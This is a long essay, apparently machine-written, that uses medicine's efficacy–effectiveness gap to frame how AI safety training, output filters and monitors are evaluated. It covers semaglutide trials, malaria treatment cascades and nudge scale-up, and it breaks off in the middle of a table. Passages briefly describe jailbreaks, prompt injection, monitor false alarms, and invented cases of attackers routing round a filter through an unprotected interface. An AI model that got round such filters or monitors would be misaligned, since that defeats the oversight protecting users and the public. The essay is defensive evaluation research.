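# The Efficacy–Effectiveness Gap in Medicine as a Model for AI Safety Techniques

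## Efficacy, effectiveness and AI safety techniques

In medicine, the efficacy–effectiveness gap is the difference between a treatment's effect in a controlled trial and its effect in routine care. Semaglutide, a weekly injection for obesity, is a recent example. In the STEP-1 trial, patients who took it alongside a lifestyle programme lost an average of 15% of their body weight over 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for patients given a placebo and the same programme. Patients taking it in routine care lost about 8% in a year, according to an analysis cited in *Weight trajectories after last tirzepatide or semaglutide prescription*.

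Only 7–11% of patients stopped taking semaglutide or the similar drug tirzepatide in the trials that led to their approval, whereas studies of routine care have found more than half stopping within a year. *Real‐world titration, persistence & weight loss of semaglutide and tirzepatide* followed patients at a specialist obesity clinic whose insurance consistently covered both drugs. They stayed on treatment longer than other routine patients, and their weight loss came close to the trial results, although many still had trouble reaching the best dose. Much of the drugs' lost effectiveness in routine care is therefore probably due to delivery (cost, side effects, access, support) rather than the drugs themselves. The comparison is rough because the patients and follow-up times differ, and the routine-care figure has no placebo group.

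Efficacy is the effect of an intervention under controlled, favourable conditions, and effectiveness is its effect in routine use. In *Can it work?*, Haynes (1999) expressed the distinction as two questions, "Can it work?" and "Does it work in practice?" Haynes added that almost all clinical trials assess efficacy, because they typically enrol carefully diagnosed patients who are at high risk, have no other serious illness and are likely to follow the treatment. A treatment can have efficacy without effectiveness. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* therefore points out that, if a treatment disappoints in routine care and had no earlier efficacy trial, nobody can tell whether it never worked or was not delivered to patients as intended.

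### From two kinds of trial to implementation science

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so that the groups should differ only in the treatment. In 1967 the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch argued that such trials had two purposes, although most statisticians had assumed a single, self-evident purpose since a British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis made the method famous in 1948. They also argued that most trials confused the two. An explanatory trial tests a hypothesis about how a treatment acts, while a pragmatic trial helps doctors choose between treatments for the patients they will actually see.

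*Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* retells their example of a cancer that doctors treat with radiotherapy, where the trial tests whether taking a sensitising drug for 30 days beforehand improves the result. An explanatory trial delays radiotherapy until day 31 in both groups, so that the drug is the only difference between them. A pragmatic trial starts radiotherapy at once for the patients who do not get the drug, because no doctor would make them wait a month without a reason. The drug might well sensitise tumours and still give worse results than prompt radiotherapy. Both designs are sound, but the comparison group determines which question the trial answers.

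Schwartz and Lellouch applied the same distinction to patients who drop out. On the explanatory view, someone who stops the treatment was perhaps unsuited to it, so the analysis may exclude them. On the pragmatic view, stopping is part of normal use, so the analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Regulators now require this "intention-to-treat" analysis for nearly all trials. Excluding everyone who stopped semaglutide would hide much of what goes wrong with it in routine care. Later writers have softened the distinction. *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* concludes that one design can sometimes serve both aims, that compromises are sometimes possible, and that the aims are only rarely incompatible.

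The best-known book on the subject is *Effectiveness and efficiency* (1972), in which the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane argued for randomised trials as the way to judge treatments. The book's vocabulary still causes confusion. *Why Only Efficiency, and Not Efficacy, Matters in Psychotherapy Practice* records that Cochrane wrote "effectiveness" for what researchers now call efficacy, because he disliked the word "efficacy". He used "efficiency" for what they now call effectiveness. The present usage owes more to the health-promotion researcher Brian Flay, who defined efficacy and effectiveness trials in 1986.

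Implementation science is the study of how people put proven interventions into routine practice and keep them there. It grew out of repeated cases in public health, education and social protection where interventions that had worked in studies failed in ordinary settings. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* describes one such case, oral rehydration therapy, a solution of salt and sugar for diarrhoea. The solution worked, but clinicians preferred intravenous drips, mothers cared more about stopping the diarrhoea than replacing fluid, and distribution was weak. Its use spread only after programmes trained mothers and community health workers to prepare the solution themselves. Writers in the field call this loss of effectiveness outside studies a "voltage drop" or, as in *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't*, the "implementation gap".

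Efficacy and effectiveness research tests whether an intervention works, while implementation research studies how to get people and organisations to use it. *Implementation science* notes that implementation research normally requires prior evidence that the intervention works. This matters for AI safety because many of its techniques lack such evidence from outside the laboratory.

Four of the field's terms carry over. Fidelity is how closely delivery follows what the designers specified. A clinic that leaves out the lifestyle programme delivers the STEP-1 treatment with low fidelity. Dose is how much of an intervention a recipient gets, measured by frequency, duration or intensity. A patient who stops after four months has had about a third of a year's injections. Coverage is the share of cases needing an intervention that receive it. Semaglutide's coverage falls when insurers will not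 pay for it, however well it works in the patients who get it. Adaptation is any change to an intervention or its delivery, planned or unplanned. Health researchers have instruments for scoring fidelity, and malaria researchers multiply the proportions retained at successive steps of delivery to estimate how much protection remains.

### AI safety techniques and their laboratory tests

An AI safety technique is any method meant to reduce harm from an AI system. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They can write prose and code and, when connected to other software, act on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes 17 kinds of technical safeguard. Of these, safety training, filters and monitors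 most directly aim to stop a user's request from leading to a harmful result.

Safety training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards highly rated ones. In adversarial training, developers write attacks on the model, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its refusals), and train it to withstand them. In a laboratory test, evaluators send the model harmful requests, plain or wrapped in jailbreaks, and count how many it fulfils. Developers report similar figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of these attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but was still relatively high at the end of that period.

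A filter sits outside the main model, reads what the user sends or what the model writes back, and blocks whatever looks harmful. It is often a second, smaller model. Testers run the filter on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and measure the share of harmful examples it catches and the share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake.

A monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm when it detects a problem. Some monitors scan conversations for signs of misuse. Others read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, or look for warning signs in its internal computations. To test a monitor, researchers mix known misbehaviour into a batch of records and count how much of it the monitor flags at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Such a test usually doesn't measure whether a person reads the alarm, believes it and acts in time, although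 the protection depends on this in use.

By analogy with medicine, these are all efficacy tests, because the researcher chooses the requests, the model version and the surrounding software. In deployment, other people make those choices.

### Protection as a difference between two conditions

The protective effect of a technique is the harm that occurs without it minus the harm that occurs with it, in the same setting. If *H*₀ is the harm without the technique and *H*₁ the harm with it, the protective effect is

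*P* = *H*₀ − *H*₁

and the efficacy–effectiveness gap is *P* in the laboratory minus *P* in routine use. Measuring the gap therefore takes four quantities. The semaglutide figures supply three: the trial effect is 15% less 2.4%, or 12.6 percentage points, but the 8% from routine care has nothing to set against it.

A score for the protected system alone does not show how much the safety technique contributes. In an invented example, two models with safety training each give 5 harmful answers to the same 100 dangerous requests about chemistry. Without the training, model A would give 90 harmful answers, and model B would give only 8 because it knows little chemistry. The training therefore prevents 85 harmful answers in A and 3 in B.

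FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has made this argument to developers and regulators. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) asked companies to test each model twice, once with no safeguards and once as users will meet it. Testing only the protected system cannot distinguish a model with no dangerous abilities from one that has them but reliably refuses to use them. A model that complies with dangerous requests but has no dangerous abilities may be safe to release today, but its safeguards need work before the company uses them on a more capable successor. A model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses such requests may be safe behind a company's own interface, but releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) would not be safe, because anyone could then remove the refusals.

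When they wrote, few companies reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but published no matching results for the versions with safeguards, and Google published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to versions with safeguards.

FAR.AI also tried the idea on four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. But o1 scored 70–75% on a test of related knowledge and Gemini about 45%, so refusals were probably blocking much more in o1. GPT-4o knew about as much as o1 and complied with half the requests. These results illustrate the idea but don't measure protection, because the researchers had no access to unprotected versions and used harmless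 exam questions as a stand-in. It also wouldn't make sense to subtract the percentage of requests fulfilled from the percentage of questions answered correctly. To estimate *P*, researchers would have to put the same requests to the protected and unprotected versions of a model and count the same harm in each.

It also needs an unprotected version of the model. Developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, which leaves no earlier, unguarded version to test. Bowen and colleagues note that someone then has to build a "helpful-only" model on purpose.

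Even then, the radiotherapy problem returns, though this is an inference from medicine and not a finding about AI. Suppose a filter catches 90 of every 100 harmful answers. If it is tested on a helpful-only model that answers every dangerous request, it prevents 90 harmful answers per 100 requests. If it is added to a model already trained to refuse 95 of those requests, it can prevent at most 5, and fewer if it tends to miss the same requests that the training misses. A researcher who wants to know whether the filter recognises harmful text should use the helpful-only model, but a company deciding whether to pay for the filter needs to compare its existing product with and without it.

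### How far safeguards are proven in use

Bengio and colleagues write that technical safeguards have not all been "equally proven in the real world". As an example, they say that developers use adversarial training on almost all leading models, while methods that interpret a model's inner workings or prove properties of it mathematically have seen little use in products. This is evidence about adoption, and it doesn't show how much harm adversarial training prevents once millions of people are using the model.

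The synthesis lists where evidence is missing: how well safeguards work across diverse uses, how far anyone can mitigate emerging risks in real-world conditions, and how robust safeguards are for different communities and smaller companies. Better answers would require more data on how people use deployed models, and developers differ widely in how much they share. The synthesis covers research published before December 2025, so it does not include what developers have learned since.

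Part of the problem is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. Good results on a test that cannot detect such a change are weak evidence that a safety technique will provide protection after release.

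The synthesis also compares layers of AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but much stronger together. Epidemiologists can estimate what a vaccine adds by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but a developer that applies the same safeguard to every user at once cannot make that comparison.

### Earlier uses of implementation science for AI

Researchers have already applied implementation science to AI, mostly to get useful tools adopted. Writing about medical imaging, Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues (2026) note in *What is Implementation Science; and Why It Matters* that most AI studies never get beyond proofs of concept or tests on old records. They want hospitals to track adoption, fidelity and sustained use, and to involve clinicians from the design stage onward.

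An existing framework tests AI tools at four levels: the model, the product, the user's behaviour and the final impact. IDinsight, which evaluates development programmes, argues that this framework covers the user but neglects everyone else. Even if a midwife uses an AI tool perfectly to identify high-risk pregnancies, mothers will be no safer if there is no transport or the referral hospital is full. IDinsight therefore recommends a process evaluation, which compares how a programme ran with how it was meant to run, before anyone pays for an impact trial.

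Predictive algorithms have had mixed results in public institutions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) reviews algorithms that advise judges, doctors, teachers and caseworkers, and notes that they sometimes fail to improve outcomes even when their predictions are accurate. In one large pilot, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for job-seekers. An early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin appears to have had little or no effect on students. But in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

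Applying the findings about these tools to safety techniques is again an inference, and the comparison is imperfect. Hospitals and schools can check whether a tool brought the benefit they adopted it for, but a harm that a safety technique prevented is harder to observe. When the technique fails, the harm may fall on someone who never used the system. Some users also try to defeat safety techniques, which patients seldom do with a medicine. The closest case in the review by Liu and colleagues is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, so many that staff might start to ignore them. An AI monitor that flags suspicious conversations for human reviewers could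 fail in the same way.

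## How a protective effect shrinks between trial and routine use

Malaria treatment, like a sepsis alert, works only through a chain of steps. A parent has to take a feverish child to a provider, the provider has to supply the right drug, and the child has to finish the course. An effectiveness cascade turns such a chain into arithmetic, by multiplying the treatment's efficacy by the share retained at each step of delivery:

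effectiveness = efficacy × share retained at step 1 × share retained at step 2 × …

Littrell, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Documenting malaria case management coverage in Zambia*, calculated a cascade for children under five. They took the efficacy of the standard drug, artemether-lumefantrine, to be 100%. In a national household survey, 55% of children with a recent fever had gone to a health facility or a community health worker. A separate survey of 149 health facilities supplied the other shares. Staff gave a malaria blood test to 71% of feverish young children, 86% of those who tested positive received the drug, and 73% of the carers who received it understood how to give it. The result is

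100% × 55% × 71% × 86% × 73% = 25%

Among children under five, each step kept more than half of the cases, but together the steps reduced the drug's benefit to 25%. For people aged five and over, the figure was 15%. A better drug would not have raised these figures, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one. Nobody followed the same children from fever to recovery, so the 25% is a calculated figure rather than an observed cure rate. Carers who understand the instructions may also still not follow them.

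### The malaria equations

Zambia's cascade has a single path, through official providers. In many countries people also buy pills from shops and street vendors, and some of those pills work. Galactionova, Tediosi and colleagues (2015), in *Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management*, therefore built a branching version for 43 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Their main measure, effective coverage (*E*), is the probability that an episode of malaria fever ends in a cure, meaning that the patient recovers and the parasites are gone:

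*E* = *A* × Σ *P*(*p*) × [ Σ *D*(*p*,*d*) × *H*(*p*,*d*) × *T*(*p*,*d*) ]

The outer sum runs over the kinds of provider *p*, and the inner sum over the drugs *d*. The terms are:

- *A*: the share of malaria fevers for which anyone seeks care.
- *P*(*p*): the share of those fevers that go to provider *p*, either formal (hospitals, health centres, community health workers) or informal (pharmacies, shops, street vendors).
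- *D*(*p*,*d*): the share of provider *p*'s malaria patients who get drug *d*.
- *H*(*p*,*d*): the share of those patients who complete the course.
- *T*(*p*,*d*): the cure rate of drug *d* when it comes from provider *p*.

The cure rate has an equation of its own:

*T*(*p*,*d*) = (1 − *Q*(*p*,*d*)) × (1 − *R*(*d*)) × (1 − *C*(*d*))

Here *Q* is the share of the drug that is counterfeit or substandard, *R* is the share of infections that resist it, and *C* is the share of non-resistant infections that it fails to clear. *C* comes from controlled trials, so 1 − *C* is the drug's efficacy against non-resistant infections.

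The averages that Galactionova and colleagues used show how much the source of a drug matters. They put *C* at about 2% for artemether-lumefantrine, assuming no resistance to it in Africa, and assumed that formal providers stock only genuine drugs. A completed course from a clinic then cures about 98% of patients. In the informal sector, about 17% of the drug is substandard, so the cure rate falls to 81%. They used sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, an older drug, to represent all other treatments. It fails about 40% of the time even when genuine, and about 33% of informal supplies are substandard, so a completed course from the informal sector cures only about 40% of patients.

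A stricter measure, systems effectiveness (*S*), counts only the fevers that formal services (*f*) cure with the recommended first-line drug (*a*). It follows one branch of the calculation:

*S* = *A* × *P*(*f*) × *D*(*f*,*a*) × *H*(*f*,*a*) × *T*(*f*,*a*)

Effective coverage ranged from 8% to 72% across the 43 countries, though the range is 7% (Somalia) to 71% (Botswana) in the more detailed results. Systems effectiveness ranged from 0.1% to 68%. The weakest step varied by country. In Angola, few people sought care, but those who did were generally treated well. In Djibouti, the main obstacle was getting the first-line drug.

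Nigeria shows why the weakest step matters. People there sought care for 84% of malaria fevers, among the highest shares in the region, but fewer than 32% of fevers were cured. Only about a tenth of those who sought care received the recommended treatment. If every provider had supplied the first-line drug and nothing else had changed, about 63% of fevers would have been cured. Getting every patient to a provider would have helped much less. Galactionova and colleagues estimate that it would have raised the share cured to 46%, but their equation gives about 38%, because *E* is proportional to *A* and 32% × 100/84 is about 38%.

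Only the figures for care-seeking rest on reasonably good data. Galactionova and colleagues applied one value for drug quality and one for resistance to all 43 countries. They also assumed that a substandard drug or an unfinished course never cures anyone, which probably makes the estimates too low. The adherence figures, however, may be too high, because many come from field studies that gave patients free drugs and careful counselling, and sometimes told them to expect a follow-up visit. Like efficacy trials, these studies measured what happens under better conditions than routine care. For these reasons, Galactionova and colleagues warn against using the estimates to identify the failings of a particular country.

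### From 98% to 38%

Galactionova and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that artemisinin-based combination drugs fell from 98% efficacy to about 38% effectiveness in Rufiji, a rural area of Tanzania, in 2006. The estimate comes from *A Research Agenda for Malaria Eradication* (malERA Consultative Group on Health Systems and Operational Research, 2011), which attributes the loss to four factors: limited access to treatment, poor diagnosis that sent drugs to the wrong patients, providers who did not follow the guidelines, and patients who did not finish the course. Its text does not give each factor's share of the loss. Overall, 38/98, or about 39%, of the drugs' efficacy remained. Four steps that each preserved about 79% would produce that result, but so could one large loss and three small ones.

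Later surveys in Rufiji put effectiveness below 20%. MESA's *Responding to efficacy decay analysis of Artemisinin-based Combination Therapy (ACT)*, a project summary from an alliance for malaria eradication research, describes an attempt to improve one step, prompt access to treatment. At most 40% of patients had been reaching an approved provider within 24 hours of falling ill. After a campaign to encourage earlier treatment, and as licensed drug shops spread, that share rose by about a third, to 49%, while a comparison area saw no change. The overall loss of efficacy fell by only 5%, presumably meaning percentage points. The gain was small because effectiveness is the product of all the steps, so improving one step by a third raises effectiveness by a third, which adds only about five or six points to a figure below 20%. The researchers re-measured only access and reused older figures for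 the other steps, so they calculated this gain rather than observing it in patients.

The method is still not standardised. *malERA* (2017), an update of the 2011 agenda, lists the tools and procedures for this kind of analysis as still to be developed.

### Dose dilution in a trial

An average effect can also shrink within a randomised trial, where the cause is easier to see. If some people randomly chosen to be offered a treatment never take it, the average effect across everyone offered it will be smaller than the effect on those who took it. This is dose dilution, a fall in the average effect because part of the target group gets less than the tested dose, or none.

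Let *c* be the share of people who take the treatment if someone offers it. Call them takers and the rest refusers. Random assignment puts the same mix of both in each group, apart from chance. In the control group nobody is treated, so the average outcome is

*c* × (untreated takers) + (1 − *c*) × (untreated refusers)

In the group that receives the offer, the takers are treated and the refusers are not, so the average is

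*c* × (treated takers) + (1 − *c*) × (untreated refusers)

When one average is subtracted from the other, the refusers cancel out:

effect of being assigned the treatment = *c* × effect of the treatment on takers

Suppose 60% of people would take a treatment if assigned to it, and the rest would refuse. Of those who would take it, 50% recover without it and 70% recover with it. Those who would refuse are sicker, and only 30% of them recover in either group. The recovery rate is then 42% in the control group and 54% in the group assigned to treatment. Assignment therefore raises the recovery rate by 12 percentage points, which is 60% of the 20-point effect on people who take the treatment.

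The formula depends on several assumptions. Assignment must be random. The offer itself must not change the outcome of people who refuse, as it might if it prompted them to see another doctor. Nobody in the control group may get the treatment. If some do, *c* becomes the difference in take-up between the two groups, and the formula also requires that nobody would do the opposite of their assignment whichever group they were in. One person's treatment must not affect another's outcome, which is doubtful for malaria because curing one patient can protect the neighbours. Taking the treatment must also be all or nothing. Someone who stops semaglutide after four months is neither a taker nor a refuser, and estimating the effect on such patients requires knowing how the benefit varies with the dose.

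Leaving the refusers out instead of using the formula can overstate the effect. In the example, that would compare treated takers, 70% of whom recover, with the whole control group, 42% of whom recover. The apparent effect would be 28 points, not the true 20, because takers were healthier to begin with. Schwartz and Lellouch's explanatory analysis, which may exclude patients who stop treatment, runs this risk.

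### Stating which effect is meant

The invented trial has two correct results, 12 points and 20 points, which measure different effects. An estimand states exactly which effect is meant by specifying the population, the conditions being compared, the outcome, and how to handle cases in which delivery failed. The 12 points are the effect of offering the treatment to everyone eligible, whether or not they take it. The 20 points are the effect of taking it, among people who would take it if offered. Neither result shows what the treatment would do for refusers, because no refusers in the trial were treated. Persuading everyone to take the treatment therefore might not raise the average effect from 12 points to 20.

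Malaria researchers use "effectiveness" for different quantities. *Global estimation of anti-malarial drug effectiveness* (Rathmes, Rumisha and colleagues, 2020) estimates that artemisinin-based drugs were 71.8% effective worldwide in 2016–2019. Over the whole study period, their effectiveness was 29.6% below their efficacy in trials. The paper measures the chance of successful treatment for an infected person who has received a drug, while Galactionova and colleagues' measure covers every malaria fever, including those for which nobody sought care. A country with good clinics that are hard to reach could score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

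Rathmes and colleagues began their estimate with 232 efficacy trials. They used results from a modified intention-to-treat analysis as a proxy for effectiveness, then adjusted for drug quality, adherence and local conditions such as access to health care. The adjustments were necessary because even an analysis that counts every dropout covers only people who entered a trial.

Efficacy and effectiveness figures may therefore differ partly because they measure different effects, and partly because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing trials. For an AI filter, one estimand is the harm prevented across a whole product by switching the filter on, and another is the harm prevented in the requests that the filter screens. Researchers can calculate the protective effect *P* for either, but an efficacy–effectiveness gap means little if the laboratory figure is for one estimand and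 the routine-use figure is for the other.

### A filter with invented numbers

This example applies the cascade to an AI filter by inference from the malaria work, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a company's filter stops 95% of harmful outputs in laboratory tests. After release, it covers 80% of harmful attempts, because the rest arrive through an older interface that nobody connected to it. The filter runs at the tested setting in 90% of the attempts it covers, but in the others, business customers have lowered its sensitivity to reduce false alarms. It also keeps only 85% of its effect in long conversations, which the tests did not include.

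| Step | Share retained | Harmful outputs stopped per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 95% | 95 |
| The filter covers the attempt | 80% | 76 |
| It runs at the tested setting | 90% | 68 |
| It keeps its effect in long conversations | 85% | 58 |

The filter now stops about 58% of harmful outputs, which is 61% of its tested effect. The share that gets through rises from 5% to 42%, so more than eight times as many harmful outputs reach people as in the test. If every attempt would succeed without the filter, it prevents 95 harmful outputs per 100 attempts in the laboratory and 58 in use, a gap of 37.

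As in Nigeria, the best improvement may come from outside the part that is tested most. Raising the filter's laboratory score from 95% to 99% would increase its effectiveness in use from 58% to 61%, while raising coverage from 80% to 95% would increase it to 69%.

The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the filter stops nothing at any setting except the tested one, much as Galactionova and colleagues count an unfinished course of drugs as no treatment. If the filter works half as well at the other settings, it stops 61% of harmful attempts overall. The second is that every harmful attempt happens in a long conversation. If half happen in short ones, where the filter loses no effectiveness, it stops 63%. With both changes, it stops 67%.

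### When the multiplication misleads

The cascade is exact only if each share is measured among the cases that got through all the earlier steps. Khatib (2013) describes effective coverage for malaria this way, as a set of conditional probabilities. In the filter example, the 90% must be the share of covered harmful attempts that meet the tested setting, which could be quite different from the share of all the company's customers who use that setting.

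Separate measurements of each step usually give overall shares instead, and multiplying those assumes the failures are unrelated. Suppose the company knows only that, among all harmful attempts, 20% miss the filter, 10% involve a changed setting and 15% involve a conversation too long for the filter to work. If no attempt has more than one of these problems, 45 of every 100 have a problem and the filter stops 95% of the other 55, or about 52. If all the problems fall on the same 20 attempts, it stops 95% of the other 80, or 76. The filter could therefore stop anywhere from 52% to 76% of harmful attempts, and simple multiplication gives just one value in that range, 58%.

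Malaria estimates have this problem too. Galactionova and colleagues expect variation within a country to make true effectiveness lower than a calculation from national averages, but variation can also make it higher. For example, a country might have two equally large districts, one where 90% of patients seek care and 90% of those get the right drug, and another where both shares are 30%. Each share averages 60% across the districts, and multiplying the averages gives 36%. But 81% of patients in the first district and 9% in the second get the right drug, an average of 45%. If the districts swapped their shares for getting the right drug, the true figure would be 27%.

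The shares must also be weighted by harm rather than by traffic. A company can easily count the requests that pass through a filter, but most requests are harmless. The older interface in the example might carry 2% of all requests and 20% of the harmful attempts. The filter would then cover 98% of traffic but only 80% of harmful attempts. If each harmful attempt through the older interface also did five times as much damage as one elsewhere, the filter would cover only 44% of the potential harm, and the cascade would fall from 58% to about 32%. Finding the harmful attempts that bypass the filter is a separate measurement problem. Malaria surveys have a milder version of this problem because they count fevers, many of which are not malaria. Galactionova and colleagues had to assume that people seek care for malaria as often as for other fevers.

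Coverage can also change because people respond to the filter. Suppose users with harmful aims discover that the older interface has no filter, and enough of them switch to it that coverage of harmful attempts falls from 80% to 40%. The filter then stops only about 29% of harmful outputs, though it would still score 95% in the laboratory. A company that counted only blocked outputs would see them fall by half and could mistake this for a fall in harmful attempts.

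### Drug resistance and deliberate evasion

Some medical treatments lose their effect because their target changes. Widespread use of malaria drugs, for example, has favoured the parasites that can survive them. Resistance to chloroquine, once a standard malaria drug, appeared in Southeast Asia and South America in the late 1950s and later spread to Africa, as Rathmes and colleagues recount. Resistance to its replacement, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, soon followed. Tanzania changed its standard malaria drug in 2001 and again in 2006, according to Masanja's thesis on malaria care in the country. Resistance to artemisinin has been reported since the mid-2000s, first in the Greater Mekong region of Southeast Asia.

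Rathmes and colleagues list substandard medicines, self-treatment and poor adherence among the possible causes of resistance, so low adherence (*H*) this year may raise resistance (*R*) in later years, although they are separate numbers in the equations. A badly delivered AI filter might do similar delayed harm if its inconsistent blocking helped attackers learn what gets through, but this is speculation by analogy.

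Mosquitoes are a closer parallel to users who change routes. *A Research Agenda to Underpin Malaria Eradication* (Alonso, Brown et al., 2011) explains that the global eradication campaign of 1955–1969 underestimated mosquitoes that feed outdoors, which insecticide on indoor walls could not reach. Masanja cites a study in rural Tanzania where, after more people began using treated bed nets, a larger proportion of the remaining mosquitoes fed outdoors. This could happen without any mosquito changing its habits, if the nets killed the indoor feeders and left the outdoor ones.

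The same ambiguity affects the filter. Coverage of harmful attempts could fall from 80% to 40% because people moved to the older interface, or because the filter discouraged most harmful attempts through the main one. In the first case, there are still 100 attempts, and the number of harmful outputs getting through rises from 42 to 71. In the second, the 20 attempts through the older interface continue while those through the main one fall from 80 to about 13, and only about 24 harmful outputs get through. The cascade gives the same share of harmful attempts stopped, 29%, in both cases. To tell them apart, the company would have to know the total number of harmful attempts as well as the share the filter covered.

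The comparison with drug resistance fails because attackers adapt deliberately. Resistance begins with chance mutations and spreads over years as resistant parasites survive treatment, whereas an attacker can study a filter, try a different approach minutes later, switch to an unprotected route and tell others what worked. This also weakens the AI equivalent of combination therapy, which has worked well against malaria. The therapy pairs artemisinin with a second drug because either drug will probably kill a parasite that survives the other. Rathmes and colleagues associate a good partner drug with lasting effectiveness, and warn that partner drugs that work in similar ways can encourage resistance. Two AI filters that work differently may likewise catch more than one filter would, but an attacker can search for a request that passes both.

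Developers also have an advantage, since they can update a filter much faster than anyone can develop a new drug. Attackers and developers can therefore both quickly change how well a filter works. The main household surveys behind the malaria estimates take place about every five years in each country, which Galactionova and colleagues already consider too infrequent. An estimate of a filter's coverage could be out of date within days of someone publishing a way around it.

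## Studies that compare an intervention before and after scale-up

A cascade estimates the efficacy–effectiveness gap from separate measurements of each step. Researchers can also measure the gap directly, by comparing an intervention's effect in a first trial with its effect once an ordinary organisation delivers it to many more people. Most of these comparisons come from public health and public policy, and they usually find that the effect shrinks. In the largest comparison, most of the apparent loss came from first results that were too high, rather than from delivery.

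### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a change in how an organisation presents a choice, without removing options or adding a financial incentive. In one trial, members of the US armed forces received a simplified, personalised email about re-enrolling in a savings plan instead of the standard one.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared two collections of randomised nudge trials. One held 26 trials from academic journals, covering 74 nudges and about 505,000 people. The other held 126 trials by two "nudge units" that help American federal agencies and city governments test nudges. These trials covered 241 nudges and more than 23 million people. The units had kept a record of every trial since 2015, whatever its result, and researchers had written up only 16 of the 126 as academic papers.

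The journal nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, from 26.0% in the control groups. The government nudges raised it by 1.4 points, from 17.3%. Both increases are differences between two conditions, like the protective effect *P*, so taken at face value they show that nudges lose 84% of their effect at scale.

Sample size was one clear difference between the collections. The median group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government trials. Small samples inflate an average when journals and researchers favour positive results, though not by themselves. Suppose a nudge raises take-up from 20% to 22%, and many teams test it with about 360 people in each group. The standard error is then about 3 percentage points, so a result is statistically significant only if it reaches about 6 points.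 About one trial in ten reaches that threshold by chance. If only those trials are published, the published average is about 7 points, more than three times the true effect. With 13,000 people in each group, nearly every trial is significant and the published average is very close to 2 points.

DellaVigna and Linos found signs of this selective publication in the journals. Among papers whose strongest result was within one standard error of the usual threshold for significance, nine were above it and only two were below. The government trials had no such imbalance. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result was about a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with a significant one. Some of the unpublished trials were probably never submitted, because researchers often don't write up a disappointing result.

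They then used a statistical model to estimate what the journal average would have been if every trial had been published. The estimate was 3.9 points, so selective publication accounts for 4.8 points of the 7.3-point gap between the two collections, or 66%. In versions of the model that also account for the kind of nudge, the share is 77%, and DellaVigna and Linos summarise it as about 70%. Differences in the kind of nudge explain roughly another 20%. For example, 28% of the journal nudges involved meeting people in person, compared with fewer than 1% of the government nudges, and the in-person journal nudges had an average effect of 14.8 points.

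According to the model, if the government nudges kept their true effects but had the journals' small samples and selective publication, their average effect would appear to be 3.35 points instead of 1.4. With selective publication but large samples, it would appear to be 2.4 points, and with small samples but no selective publication, it would stay at 1.4.

The 70% is uncertain. The standard error on the 66% estimate is 26 percentage points, and in the working-paper version DellaVigna and Linos (2020) had concluded that selective publication could explain the whole difference. The government units also did not repeat the journals' nudges, so the trials are not matched pairs. Some of the difference attributed to the kind of nudge in the model may be an effect of scale, since a city can email 10,000 residents far more easily than it can visit them. On a five-point scale of how close their final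 designs were to what they had wanted, staff at the units gave a 3 and academic researchers gave a 4. A lack of academic expertise was probably not the problem, because government trials that involved university faculty had an average effect of 1.0 point, no better than the rest.

Even so, it would be a mistake to divide 1.4 by 8.7 and blame delivery for the missing 84%, because most of that missing effect never existed. People with experience of routine delivery seem less prone to this mistake. Before seeing the results, the median academic forecast an effect of 4.0 points for the government trials, while the median nudge practitioner forecast 1.95.

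### Physical activity programmes

Measuring the same intervention before and after scale-up avoids the problem of comparing different interventions. Lane, McCrabb and colleagues (2021), in *How effective are physical activity interventions when they are scaled-up*, looked for programmes that had significantly increased physical activity in a randomised trial and were then deliberately delivered on a larger scale. They found ten, and six of these still significantly improved at least one measure at scale. They divided each programme's effect at scale by its effect in the first trial to get the share it kept. The scale-up penalty is the share lost, so a programme that keeps 25% of its effect has a penalty of 75%.

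Only six of the ten pairs had a measure in common. They supplied nine comparisons.

| Programme | Measure | First trial | At scale | Share kept | Control group at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAMPS (older adults) | Extra calories used in activity per week | 687 | 213 | 31% | No |
| EuroFIT (men) | Activity score after 12 weeks | 1,485 | 1,020 | 69% | Yes |
| EuroFIT | Activity score after 12 months | 844 | 894 | 106% | Yes |
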